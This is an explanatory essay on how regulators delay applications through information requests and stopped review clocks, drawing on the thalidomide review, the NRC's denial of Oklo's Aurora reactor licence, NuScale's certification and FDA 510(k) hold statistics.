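# Information requests and stopped review clocks as a way of refusing without saying no

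## Review clocks, information requests and refusals

Products such as medicines, nuclear reactors, pesticides and many medical devices may not go on sale until a government agency has examined them. In principle, the agency then approves or refuses the application. But it can also ask the company for more data and suspend its own deadline until the answers arrive. Some companies run out of money or patience at this stage and give up, which amounts to a de facto refusal, although the agency never has to issue one. A formal refusal is a reasoned decision against the application, which the company can normally challenge.

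Between 2023 and 2026, governments in Europe and the United States began questioning the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These governments mostly had weaker powers than a drug regulator. Delay gives a government leverage if it can make a company change its product or plans by threatening to keep it waiting. Whether these governments have that leverage depends on regulatory procedures much older than AI.

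### The parts of a review

A review starts when a company files a submission, which describes its product and sets out the evidence for it. The agency does a completeness check to confirm that the submission contains everything the rules require. The review clock counts the days within which the agency has promised, or is legally required, to decide. Specialists then read the submission, and if they need more to reach a decision, they send an information request, a written demand for more data or explanation. The days the company spends preparing its answers usually do not count towards the deadline, and this pause is called a clock stop. The review ends with a decision by the agency or a withdrawal by the company.

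US Food and Drug Administration guidance (FDA, 2022) on devices that closely resemble one already on sale allows 15 days for the completeness check and sets a goal of 90 days for the decision. An information request stops the clock on the day the agency sends it. The clock restarts only when the company has answered every point, and the FDA judges whether it has. If one point remains open, the FDA puts the file back on hold as of the date of the original request, as though the clock had never restarted. If the company has not answered in full within 180 days, the FDA treats the application as withdrawn.

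### A 180-day review that takes a year

Suppose a small company applies to sell a new implant, and the agency has 180 days to decide. The agency then sends the company two rounds of questions.

| Event | Calendar day | Review clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application arrives | 0 | 0 |
| File passes the completeness check | 15 | 15 |
| First information request, clock stops | 80 | 80 |
| Answers arrive, clock restarts | 190 | 80 |
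| Second information request, clock stops | 250 | 140 |
| Answers arrive, clock restarts | 320 | 140 |
| Decision | 360 | 180 |

The agency has met its deadline on the last day allowed, but the company has waited 360 days, of which 180 count as the agency's time and 180 as the company's.

That split can mislead about who caused the delay. If the first request asked for a test that any competent applicant would have included, the 110 days of the first stop are the company's fault. But if the second request, on day 250, concerned something in the original file that the reviewers could have raised on day 80, the company could have worked on both sets of answers at once. Most of the second stop is then the agency's fault, although the split counts it as the company's time. If the company never manages to answer the second request, the file lapses on day 430 under a 180-day limit like the FDA's,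 with the clock still at 140 and no deadline missed by the agency.

Agencies know that the time they spend on a review differs from the total time, which includes waiting for the company. The FDA's goals for devices include an average total time of 112 calendar days from fiscal year 2025, counting the company's days. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the European Union, allows itself 210 "active" days, and EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* puts the usual total at about a year, including clock stops.

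### Who loses while the question is open

The length of a review matters to the company only because of the default outcome, which is what the company may lawfully do while the regulator has not decided. If the product requires approval, the company may not sell it until the regulator approves it, so every day the clock is stopped is a day without sales. If the company may instead sell unless the regulator acts in time, an unanswered information request does the company very little harm, provided the request does not also stop the clock.

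That proviso decided the thalidomide case, the most famous in American drug regulation. In 1960 a company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing an application unless the FDA objected. That September the FDA gave Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had started the month before, Richardson-Merrell's application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale across Europe. Her supervisors thought the application would be easy. In recollections published by the FDA, Kelsey said that staff were sent a reminder on the fifty-ninth day of every application, in case somebody forgot and the drug became legal by accident. She understood that this had happened once.

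On 10 November 1960 Frances Kelsey of the FDA wrote to Merrell listing the gaps in its thalidomide file. She neither approved nor rejected the drug but called the application incomplete, which gave the FDA another 60 days, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts. This restarted the review clock from zero, which is harsher than stopping it. The FDA historian John Swann said in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) that this happened several times. Merrell withdrew the application on 8 March 1962, after the German manufacturer had pulled the drug over reports of severe birth defects. The FDA's short biography *Frances Oldham Kelsey* says she refused to approve it, which is fair in ordinary English, but she never issued a legal refusal and instead sent a series of letters requesting more information.

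Although the rule favoured the company on paper, Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market for eighteen months by writing a letter every 60 days. Congress changed the default later in 1962. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, the new law gave the FDA 180 days for its review, and no drug could be sold without the agency's positive decision. Under that law, the FDA could have kept thalidomide off the market without sending any letters.

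European lawyers discuss the same choice as "administrative silence". ACA-Europe, an association of the EU's highest administrative courts, distinguishes a negative model, in which silence counts as refusal, from a positive one, in which it counts as consent. Most legal systems use both. A deemed refusal at least gives the applicant a decision to appeal. Deemed consent has the weakness that thalidomide exposed. The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), on services, requires authorities to tell applicants quickly which documents are missing and how this may affect the deadline. On its *Tacit consent* page, Hillingdon Council in London promises businesses approval if it doesn't respond in time, but it puts an application on hold if it finds an error or omission.

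An unresolved matter can harm a company even where no approval is needed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulation by Delay and the SEC's Unfinished Wells Reform* criticises US Securities and Exchange Commission investigations that stay open long after the company has made its defence, with neither charges nor a closing letter. The company can carry on its business, but the open investigation continues to burden it. This harm is less definite than that of a sales ban, and harder for a regulator to target.

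### Why an agency asks again instead of refusing

Often the file really is incomplete, as thalidomide's was. Merrell had sent about thirty doctors' reports, by Kelsey's recollection, and she judged most of them "more testimonials than scientific studies". The chemist on the review, who read German, found mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist was unsure how well the body absorbed the drug. Kelsey suspected that success in Europe had made the company careless. A reviewer would have sent the November letter whether they wanted to approve the drug or refuse it.

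Agencies also have less innocent reasons for requesting information, the most obvious being that a refusal takes more work and is more open to challenge. A request has to identify a gap, but a refusal must also show that the gap justifies rejecting the application, and the applicant can then appeal. At the FDA, a drug company that insists on a ruling can ask for a hearing. The head of the drug centre then prepares a proposed order, the Commissioner decides, and the company can challenge an order refusing approval in a federal appeals court. It cannot challenge a letter listing deficiencies there. In the D.C. Circuit's *Nostrum Pharmaceuticals, LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2022), a maker of generic asthma tablets argued that such a letter amounted to a rejection because the company would not run the new studies the FDA wanted. The judges dismissed the case, writing that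 Congress had given them power over an actual rejection, "not the mere existence of disagreement over a scientific issue". A company can also sue over the delay itself, though Gavoor and Platt (2025) call the American test for such claims "malleable and increasingly ineffective".

Information requests also help officials avoid blame, because it is hard to attack an official for asking a question that the company cannot answer. In September 1961 Merrell brought its clinical investigators to a conference with the FDA. Kelsey remembered it as an ordeal, since such outsiders tended to think the agency obstructive. The criticism stopped when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy and nobody had the data. If Kelsey had flatly refused, the argument would have been about her judgment.

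*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) gives a mathematical model of a drug regulator that cares about its reputation. As trial results arrive, the agency revises its estimate of µ, the rate at which a drug would harm people once on sale. Approval brings a political benefit, A, from the patients and firms who wanted the drug. It also causes continuing harm to the agency's reputation, which totals µ/δ when discounted at a rate δ. If the agency knew µ exactly, it would approve whenever µ was below δA. But it is uncertain about µ, and it treats approval as irreversible because a recall would not restore its reputation. It therefore waits until its estimate is some way below δA, and the margin it requires shrinks only as evidence accumulates. The agency in the model has no power to reject a drug, yet Carpenter proved that some fraction of products would never be approved. He called this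 result "De Facto Rejection without a Rejection Option".

In the model, approval comes sooner when the political benefit A is larger, so an agency finds it hard to delay a product that many people want. The model also implies that delay falls hardest on small firms, because a start-up with one product may not survive a wait that an established company can absorb. But slowness doesn't prove that an agency is avoiding a decision. The agency in the model waits because it is still learning, which is rational, yet from outside it would look much like an agency that had quietly made up its mind.

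### Safety cases

Reviewers are probably most tempted to keep asking for information when the file is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to many other fields, including cars and healthcare, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their policies for frontier models. In the older industries, engineers build the case from the start of design and maintain it until the system is retired. The paper objects that AI safety cases mostly argue, after the model exists, that tests have found nothing wrong with it. It warns of "paper safety", in which the document serves only to approve a decision already made.

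A safety case has no pass mark. The regime sets goals, and the developer chooses how to meet them and how to argue the case. A regulator who wants to reject the case must say which step fails and defend that view against the people who built the system. To ask for more evidence, the regulator needs only a doubt about one step, and a long argument has many steps to question in turn. AI makes this problem worse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the traditional method relies on stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack.

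Regulators can limit their own use of information requests to put off a refusal. Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, normally allows its staff two information requests on a new safety case. Under its *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025), staff must reject a case that still falls short after that, and NOPSEMA prefers a negative decision on time to further questions. This is easier because rejection there is fairly mild, as the operator must first get a chance to amend the case and resubmit it. NOPSEMA can still delay a decision. According to its *OPGGS Regulations* page, it may accept the case, reject it or propose a new timeframe within its 90 days.

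### Telling a de facto refusal from an ordinary review

Length alone proves little, so it is better to look at the questions and at what became of the answers. Three tests help.

An information request amounts to a refusal if the applicant could not have answered it. An applicant can supply a missing trial, even an expensive one, but cannot prove that a product will never hurt anyone. Kelsey asked Merrell for case histories of women who had taken thalidomide throughout pregnancy. Such women existed, because the drug had been on sale in Europe since about 1957. Merrell was unwilling to run a study and offered a warning on the label instead.

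In an honest review, the list of open points gets shorter as the applicant answers them, or grows for a reason that someone can name. Thalidomide's list grew in early 1961 because Kelsey found new evidence, a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients with nerve damage. It is a worse sign when reviewers reopen settled points, or raise old ones late, with nothing new to prompt them.

Applicants can account for much of the extra time in a review. NOPSEMA's *RMS Extract Dates for assessment 3761* (2021) covers a safety case that arrived on 9 November 2016 with a 30-day deadline and was accepted 85 days later, on 2 February 2017. The regulator first extended the deadline because the assessment was complex, and then sent an information request. The operator took 43 days to reply, about half the total time and one day inside its limit. The regulator accepted the case eight days later,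 so the answer plainly counted. At the EMA, too, the length of a clock stop depends on how long the applicant thinks it needs, subject to the agency's agreement.

In the thalidomide review, only the FDA wanted the extra time. Merrell had wanted to launch the drug for Christmas 1960, which it regarded as the season for sedatives, and then for Christmas 1961. The application failed without being refused, so the outcome was a de facto refusal. But Merrell could have answered the FDA's questions, and a proper study of the drug's use in pregnancy would probably have settled the matter against it.

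## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Oklo's Aurora reactor

Merrell gave up on thalidomide before the FDA had to decide, but Oklo, a Californian start-up, pursued a licence for its small reactor, the Aurora, until the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) formally refused it in January 2022. The NRC refused because it still did not have the information it had asked for after almost 22 months, not because it had found the reactor unsafe.

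Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without an NRC licence, so an applicant has to wait while the NRC's questions remain open. The NRC also bills the applicant by the hour for the time its staff spend asking them.

### Requests for additional information

NRC staff reviewing an application write "requests for additional information" when they need a fact that the applicant has not supplied and that they cannot reasonably infer. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2017), a report on the practice by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes its purpose as a decision that is "fully informed, technically correct, and legally defensible". Legal defensibility matters because opponents of a reactor can contest its licence at a hearing.

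Under NRC guidance, reviewers should draft their safety evaluation before they send any questions, leaving "holes" for the answers. This is a sensible check, since a question that fills no hole is probably unnecessary. Managers should also look harder at second rounds of questions and get involved early when a denial is possible.

The companies that GAO interviewed were mostly satisfied with the process, but they complained that they could not always tell what the NRC expected in an application and that staff sometimes departed from their own guidance. These companies already held licences and had to keep dealing with the NRC, so their answers are weak evidence of how a newcomer fares. The auditors also could not count the information requests, because the NRC's offices did not track how many they sent.

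Under section 2.108 of the NRC's rules, the head of the reactor office may deny an application if the applicant does not respond to an information request within 30 days or another deadline the NRC has set. NRC staff set a schedule for each review, and a late or incomplete answer delays the steps that follow. The NRC has no automatic clock stop like the FDA's.

The applicant pays for the time NRC staff spend writing questions and reading answers, as well as for its own engineers. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists a standard rate of $337 an hour and a reduced rate of $154 for advanced reactor applicants, a discount Congress created in 2024. The NRC assumes that an employee spends 1,481 hours a year on such direct work, so one full-time reviewer costs the applicant about $499,000 a year at the standard rate or $228,000 at the reduced rate.

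The NRC does not raise its total revenue by asking an applicant more questions. Congress requires it to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, and annual charges on existing licence holders cover what the hourly fees do not. More questions mostly shift costs from those licence holders to the applicant. But until recently the NRC also lost no money when a review dragged on.

### Twenty-two months on the Aurora

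On 11 March 2020, Oklo applied for a combined licence to build and operate its Aurora reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application* gives the reactor's output as about 1.5 megawatts of electricity; a large reactor produces around a thousand. The Aurora was the first advanced reactor for which the NRC accepted a combined licence application.

According to the NRC's letter *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), the staff found so many gaps during the completeness check that they could not draw up a schedule. Normally the NRC would have declined to accept the application, listed the gaps and given Oklo up to about six months to fill them. Instead, on 5 June 2020, it accepted the application under a two-step process devised for the occasion. In Step 1, which the NRC expected to take five months, Oklo would supply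 the missing information on four basic topics. The full review would follow in Step 2, and the NRC still hoped to finish within its usual 36 months.

Two of the four topics, the "maximum credible accident" and safety classification, caused nearly all the trouble. The maximum credible accident is the worst accident that the designer thinks could really happen, and the plant must be able to withstand it. Safety classification identifies the equipment that a plant relies on to prevent or limit an accident, which has to meet much stricter standards than the rest.

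Oklo had invented its own method for each and concluded that the Aurora needed no safety-class equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or hold in radioactive material. That may be true of a reactor so small, but the staff wanted to see how Oklo had reached that conclusion, because it would determine how closely they had to examine the rest of the design.

The NRC proposed meetings for early July, but Oklo could not attend until August. According to the NRC, Oklo presented the same concepts at the meetings as in its application, without the supporting technical detail. The staff sent four sets of written questions in September and also inspected Oklo's internal documents. Oklo replied on 30 October. The NRC wrote back on 17 November that it now understood the approach better but still could not define the scope of a full review. On 2 December Oklo asked the NRC to pause the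 review and stop drafting new questions.

In July 2021 Oklo submitted two general reports on its methods, which it meant to answer the open questions. NRC's *Combined License Application Documents for Aurora* includes a June letter in which Oklo asked the agency to waive its fees for reviewing the reports. In August the staff judged both reports too incomplete to review and listed five areas where the first needed more information and three where the second did. After three public meetings in September, Oklo submitted revised versions in October. On 6 January 2022 the NRC rejected the revised reports and denied the application "without prejudice", which left Oklo free to apply again.

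The dates allow a rough division of the 666 days by who had to act next.

| Period | Days | Who had to act next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 March to 5 June 2020 | 86 | NRC: completeness check |
| 5 June to 18 September 2020 | 105 | NRC: meetings and first questions |
| 18 September to 30 October 2020 | 42 | Oklo: answers |
| 30 October to 17 November 2020 | 18 | NRC: reading the answers |
| 17 November 2020 to 2 July 2021 | 227 | Oklo: the pause and the two reports |
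| 2 July to 5 August 2021 | 34 | NRC: checking the reports |
| 5 August to 19 October 2021 | 75 | Oklo: revised reports |
| 19 October 2021 to 6 January 2022 | 79 | NRC: second check and denial |

That makes 344 days for Oklo and 322 for the NRC, although the NRC spent about a month of its second period waiting for Oklo to be free to meet.

### Oklo's side

The denial surprised Oklo's founders. They told Morning Consult, in *Following NRC Denial, Oklo Says It Plans to Promptly Resubmit* (2022), that the agency had seemed enthusiastic about the reports and the application at their last meeting, in November 2021. They also blamed the pandemic. Oklo had applied days before the country locked down, and Caroline Cochran, its chief operating officer, said the company had planned for its engineers to go through the simulations with the NRC's in person. It had to prepare everything for video calls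 instead.

Oklo's surprise is hard to reconcile with the letters of June 2020, November 2020 and August 2021, in which the NRC told the company that information was missing. Oklo does have a point about the final weeks, though. The NRC held the revised reports for eleven weeks and then sent its criticism of them together with the denial, so Oklo had no chance to respond to the second assessment. Another round probably would not have helped. The staff had already warned in September that some of the planned revisions looked inadequate, and they found nothing of substance in the new versions that had not been in the old ones.

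### Was the questioning itself a refusal?

The NRC does fairly well on the three tests. Oklo could have answered the questions, since the NRC was mostly asking for the working behind Oklo's own results. It could also have avoided many of them by using a method that the industry's trade body had developed for choosing which accidents to analyse and for classifying equipment. Oklo took part in a trial of this method before applying, and the NRC endorsed it in June 2020, but Oklo preferred its own approach. A company may do that, but it then has to explain the approach to people who have never seen it before.

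The list of open topics shrank from four to two and then stayed there. The NRC closed one topic in November 2020 and merged another, on quality assurance, into safety classification. It had raised the remaining two in June 2020, so the staff were not inventing new objections as they settled old ones. The eight gaps they listed in August 2021 concerned reports that Oklo had chosen to write.

The longest wait in the table began when Oklo's reply fell short and continued because Oklo asked for a pause. But the NRC contributed to the delay by being lenient. If it had followed its usual procedure in June 2020, Oklo would have learned after three months that its application was not good enough, and would have had about six more months to fix it or withdraw. Instead, the two-step process kept open an application that the agency did not yet have the means to review.

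A month before the denial, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a think tank that favours advanced reactors, recommended that the NRC settle novel questions early by referring them to the commissioners who head the agency. The Aurora looks like a good candidate, because whether a reactor can do without safety-class equipment is partly a question of policy. With a ruling in the summer of 2020, both sides might have known how much proof was needed.

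The NRC issued a formal refusal under section 2.108, signed and open to appeal, rather than a de facto one. But this refusal was unusually easy to issue, because the staff had only to show that their questions were still open. Rejecting the Aurora as unsafe would have required them to finish an analysis that they could not begin without information Oklo had not provided.

Denying the application for missing information also narrowed the appeal. *Oklo Aurora Combined License Application* (Federal Register, 2022) gave Oklo until 10 February to demand a hearing and required it to point to specific statements already on file that answered the NRC's questions. A hearing would have been about the paperwork, and Oklo could not have used it to get a ruling on whether its reactor was safe. Oklo said it would reapply. If an applicant neither satisfies the agency nor withdraws, persistent questioning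 ends in a decision that the applicant failed to answer, which leaves the original question about the product open.

### NuScale, which answered

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, shows what it took to satisfy the NRC in the same years. It sought certification for a small reactor design so that future customers could use it without the NRC reviewing the design again. NuScale began discussions with the agency in 2008 and submitted an application of about 12,000 pages at the end of 2016. The NRC accepted the application for review in March 2017, sent hundreds of questions, and completed its safety evaluation about 41 months later, in August 2020. It formally certified the design in January 2023. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application, and gave the NRC's auditors over two million pages of supporting documents.

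NuScale faced far more questions than Oklo and waited longer, so neither the number of questions nor the length of a review is a reliable sign of a hidden refusal. The two cases differed in the answers the NRC received. The NRC left three technical matters in NuScale's design, including the stability of the steam generators, for later applicants to resolve, yet one of its complaints about Oklo's reports was that they left issues open for later applicants. These positions are consistent, because NuScale's exceptions were narrow and the staff had a complete analysis of the surrounding issues, but a start-up could understandably find this hard to predict.

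The comparison also makes the process look slightly better than it is, because NuScale had backing from the engineering company Fluor and federal money for part of the work. A regulator that asks for this much evidence will lose some applicants who could have supplied it with more money, and their failures will look the same as those of applicants who had none to supply.

The NRC's second NuScale review, for a more powerful version of the design, was faster than the first. It took about 22 months, from acceptance in July 2023 to approval in May 2025, which is about as long as the NRC spent on the Aurora without starting the main review.

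### From 36 months to 18

The 36 months that the NRC promised Oklo came from the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, which requires the agency to publish a schedule for each type of application and to report certain delays. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 set a time limit for final decisions on some combined licences, which the law firm Pillsbury (2026) gives as 25 months.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to replace its "nonbinding" schedules with fixed deadlines. The NRC's *NEIMA Milestone Schedules of Requested Activities of the Commission* quotes the order, which allows at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one can keep running. For comparison, the licence for the Vogtle plant in Georgia took roughly four years. The NRC immediately cut its published schedule for new reactors to 18 months. But that schedule ends with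 the staff's safety evaluation, while the order's deadline applies to the final decision, which can also involve a hearing.

Hearings used to begin only after the staff had finished their review, and they often took years. Under a rule the NRC completed in October 2026, they will start as soon as the agency admits a disputed issue. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most should take about a year. The NRC has proposed a separate route for very small reactors like the original Aurora. *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026) reports that this route could produce a licence in six months to a year.

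The fixed deadlines do not exist yet. In June 2026 the NRC put them off to "a future rulemaking". *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), Nuclear Innovation Alliance's list of the order's rules as of September, includes no rule under that name. It gives February 2027 for the main overhaul of reactor licensing.

The NRC already has a financial means of enforcing a deadline. Since 1 October 2026, it has had to cap what it charges for each review. Under the NRC fee rule, if the staff exceed the cap, they must still finish the work, and neither the applicant nor any other company pays for the excess. Previously, the applicant bore the cost of every extra question.

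The NRC may raise a cap only for "applicant failure". The failure must have been within a diligent applicant's control, must not have been caused by the NRC, and must cause substantial delay or a significant amount of extra work. The rule gives the example of an applicant that asks for a pause, as Oklo did. Oklo's thin answers would probably count too, though Oklo might have replied that the NRC never made clear what it wanted. An applicant has 45 days to dispute the new cap. Responsibility for a delay, which takes a table and some judgment to determine in the Aurora case, can now affect how much an applicant is charged.

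### Stalling or earlier rejection

If the NRC misses a deadline, the applicant still does not get a licence automatically. American drug law before 1962 did have such a rule, under which the regulator's silence counted as approval. If questions remain open in month 17, the NRC can approve the reactor anyway, refuse it, or declare an applicant failure and continue the review. A hard deadline therefore makes stalling harder but still possible.

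The Aurora case suggests that an agency is more likely to refuse an application when it has a schedule to keep. Throughout its denial letter, the NRC gave as its reason that it could not set a schedule without the missing information. If it had not needed a schedule, it could have kept asking. With 18 months for the review instead of 36, the staff would have had even less reason to accept an application with known gaps, and would probably have turned Oklo away in June 2020. That would have been better for Oklo, which would have lost only three months and paid much less in fees.

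The new limits also don't cover the early stages. The order's deadlines run from "the first required step in the regulatory process", but for its fee caps the NRC takes this to mean the day it accepts a complete application. On that reading, the Aurora's clock might never have started. Discussions before an application have no fee cap either, and the NRC expects its new system to encourage more of them. A regulator that wanted to keep a company waiting could ask its questions at this stage, billing by the hour, with no deadline. Nothing suggests that the NRC is doing this, but a deadline on the later review would create pressure to ask questions earlier.

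Some companies and other commenters predicted that the fee caps would lead NRC staff to avoid work that might exceed a cap, or lead applicants to "slow-walk" their dealings with the agency. The NRC replied that caps would make its staff identify the important safety issues sooner. The caps are two months old, so neither prediction has been tested.

A deadline can also lead a regulator to approve applications on weaker evidence, a risk researchers have studied in drug regulation. The NRC's standards for granting a licence have not changed, but its 2026 budget funds about 121 fewer full-time staff on direct work than the year before, a fall of 7%, mostly through resignations. The remaining staff have half as much time to review each reactor, and all the political pressure is towards approval. If they cannot meet both the deadline and the standards, a marginal application now seems more likely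 to get through than it was in 2022. A plainly incomplete one should fail sooner.

### Oklo finds another agency

After the denial, Jacob DeWitte, Oklo's chief executive, expected to lose only a few months and to have the Aurora running by 2025. Oklo broke ground on a much larger version in Idaho in September 2025, but through a different agency, the Department of Energy, which can authorise reactors itself under a pilot programme. World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026) reports that the department approved the new Aurora's preliminary safety analysis in June 2026, three months after the previous step. The analysis covers possible accidents and safety controls, the same subjects that had stalled the NRC's review. The design had changed and Oklo had had four more years to work on it, so the approval does not prove that the NRC was too strict.

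A second Oklo reactor, a test unit in Texas for making isotopes, has moved even faster. It achieved its first sustained nuclear reaction in August 2026, less than a year after construction began, and the department cleared it for unrestricted operation in November, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026).

Oklo still wants NRC licences for its later commercial plants. When it applies, a new NRC rule will let it rely on the Energy Department's earlier authorisation of the same design. An NRC reviewer who doubts the accident analysis may then be questioning a reactor that is already running with the Energy Department's approval. That could weaken the NRC's leverage more than an 18-month limit would, because in 2020 Oklo had to satisfy the NRC before it could build anything.

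## The Food and Drug Administration's device holds and complete response letters

The NRC's review of Aurora was a single case, but the FDA reviews thousands of products a year under published deadlines, so there is enough data to see what usually happens after it asks questions. The FDA stops the review clock for most medical devices while the maker answers, but keeps it running for new drugs. If the FDA is still not satisfied with a drug at the deadline, it normally ends the round by sending the company a letter that lists the problems, and the company can then try again.

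### A device review, day by day

Most devices that need a review go through a 510(k), named for a section of the law. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and may not sell the device until the FDA agrees.

Under FDA guidance, the review clock starts on the day the agency receives a submission that passes the completeness check. The reviewer should give the maker a substantive response by day 60. This can be a clearance if the device clearly qualifies. If only small problems remain, the reviewer can notify the maker by email and resolve them by phone and email while the clock runs, which the FDA calls interactive review. For larger problems, the reviewer sends an additional information request, which puts the submission on hold. The FDA aims to decide by day 90. If it has not decided by day 100, it must tell the maker in writing what is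 preventing a decision and when it expects to finish.

FDA rules give the maker only 30 days to answer, but the agency has not enforced this limit strictly and automatically allows the 180 days described earlier. A partial answer doesn't stop the clock, so a maker that replies on day 170 and misses one point has ten days left to fix it. If the 180 days pass without a complete answer, the FDA considers the submission withdrawn and sends what its staff call a deletion letter. The letter contains no finding about the device, and the maker can apply again from the beginning.

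If the FDA sends the request on day 60 and the maker takes the full 180 days allowed to respond, the clock restarts on calendar day 240. The FDA can then decide on day 270 and still meet its 90-day goal.

### How many submissions go on hold

The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) has nearly complete results for fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024. The FDA accepted 3,462 submissions from that year for review, and by June 2026 it had cleared or refused 3,027 of them. The table ranks those 3,027 from fastest to slowest, separately for each column.

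| Share of decided submissions | FDA's days | Maker's days | Total days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest 20% took up to | 57 | 0 | 58 |
| Fastest 40% took up to | 85 | 18 | 101 |
| Fastest 60% took up to | 88 | 73 | 158 |
| Fastest 80% took up to | 90 | 157 | 243 |
| Average | 75 | 69 | 144 |

The maker's days are the days on hold, and they account for almost half of the average. Between about 60% and 69% of the decided submissions went on hold at least once. At least 60% had some maker's days, which means the FDA stopped the clock on them. The average submission went through 1.69 rounds of review, and therefore 0.69 holds, so at most 69% can have had one.

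The table leaves out submissions that never got a decision. Makers withdrew 230 510(k)s from the same year, and the FDA deleted another 195, mostly because the maker never gave a complete answer. The total of 425 is three times the number the FDA formally refused, which was 141. Some of the 425 must have been de facto refusals. Others probably ended because the maker wanted to run a better test or lost interest in the product. The FDA's average review times cover only clearances and refusals, so a review that drags on until the maker gives up does not raise them.

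Withdrawal is even more common for new kinds of device with no equivalent on sale, which go through a separate route called De Novo. By September 2025 the FDA had closed 71 De Novo requests from fiscal year 2024. It granted 29 and declined 18, and the other 24 were withdrawn or deleted. That is a third of the requests, compared with an eighth of 510(k)s. In two fifths of the De Novo cases the maker took 177 days or more, close to the full allowance for one hold, which suggests that many of these makers were running new studies or had no answer to give.

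### Do reviewers use holds to meet their targets?

The device industry has long suspected this. According to National Law Review's *FDA Issues Analysis of Premarket Review Times Under 510(k) Program*, the average 510(k) took 90 days in 2005 and 140 in 2010. The FDA still met its own targets throughout, because they did not count days on hold. Companies said the agency was "raising the bar" by asking for information it had not wanted before.

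The FDA responded in 2011 with its *Analysis of Premarket Review Times Under the 510(k) Program*. Staff who had not worked on the reviews read the first request letters for 100 submissions, all sent within two weeks in September 2010, and the letters for 134 submissions that had received at least two. They looked for six signs of a poor submission, such as the complete absence of performance tests. They found at least one sign in 83% of the first sample and in 82% of the submissions they checked in the second. The most common sign in the first sample was an inadequate device description, found in 52% of submissions.

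Makers in the second sample got a follow-up letter mainly for two reasons, which often overlapped. In 66% of cases the maker had not fully answered the first letter, and in 63% its answer had raised a new issue, such as a test result that pointed to a safety risk. The reviewer had asked for something that should have been in the first letter in only six of the 134 cases. The staff also counted inappropriate requests, meaning those that the law or FDA policy did not allow or that the reviewer did not need for a decision. They found these in 8% of the letters in the first sample and 2% of the follow-up letters in the second.

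These numbers count against the idea that reviewers invent questions, but the FDA was assessing its own letters. The staff also read letters only from around 2010 and none from 2005, so they could show that submissions were poor but not that they had got worse. If makers had always sent in thin descriptions, something else must explain the extra 50 days. One of the six faults was a failure to follow FDA guidance or, in the second sample, a recognised standard. If the FDA had issued more guidance since 2005, failing to follow it would count as a worse submission, even though the FDA had also, in a sense, raised its requirements.

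A year later the FDA gave a less one-sided account. Faegre Drinker's *CDRH Releases Device Review Performance Data* (2012) reports that the agency attributed its decline between 2001 and 2010 to poor submissions, but also to a shortage of money and managers, inconsistency, a heavier workload, and high turnover among reviewers.

Recent figures show that targets affect when reviewers write. In fiscal year 2024, 60% of first substantive responses came on day 57 or later, just before the day-60 target, and 60% of decisions took 85 or more days on the FDA's clock. Procrastination could explain this timing, but a reviewer who is behind on day 58 also has a reason to prefer a hold. An email starting interactive review would meet the day-60 target too, but it would leave only about 30 days to finish everything. A hold gives the reviewer months to catch up, and the wait counts as the maker's time.

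Few makers answer a hold quickly, as many would if reviewers often stopped the clock over trivial questions. At least 31% of decided submissions had no hold, and about 40% spent 18 days or fewer with the maker, so at most about 9% had a hold that lasted 18 days or less. Most holds evidently involved more than a missing form, although some makers may take their time, since they pay no fee for a slow answer.

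The FDA probably puts some submissions on hold that it could settle by phone. The current definitions in its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 give "a more detailed device description" as an example of a minor issue suited to interactive review, and an inadequate description was the most common fault in the 2010 letters. A hold was often reasonable, because some of those descriptions were so poor that the reviewer could not tell what the device was for, and most letters listed several problems. But the reviewer has to judge what counts as minor, and the review-time target favors a hold because a hold stops the clock.

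In 125 of the 134 cases with a second letter in the 2011 analysis, the maker had failed to answer a question or had sent data that did not support clearance. The FDA could have refused these devices. It wrote that it sent another letter instead to give the maker "a second opportunity". Makers might well prefer that to a refusal, but it means that a long review often includes a point at which the FDA could have refused the device and chose not to.

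### Targets for total time

Until 2012 the FDA was accountable only for the days it spent on a review, and nobody was accountable for the total time. The next five-year agreement on user fees, which device makers pay towards the cost of reviews, added a goal shared by the agency and the industry for the average total time, including days on hold. The FDA can shorten that time by asking fewer and clearer questions, and makers can shorten it by sending better submissions and answering sooner. A hold still helps the FDA meet its 90-day target, but it now makes the shared goal harder to meet.

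At first this seemed to help. MPO's *Report Finds FDA Approving New High-Risk Devices* (2014) describes an analysis by the California Healthcare Institute, an industry group, that found broad improvement after years of slower reviews than before user fees began.

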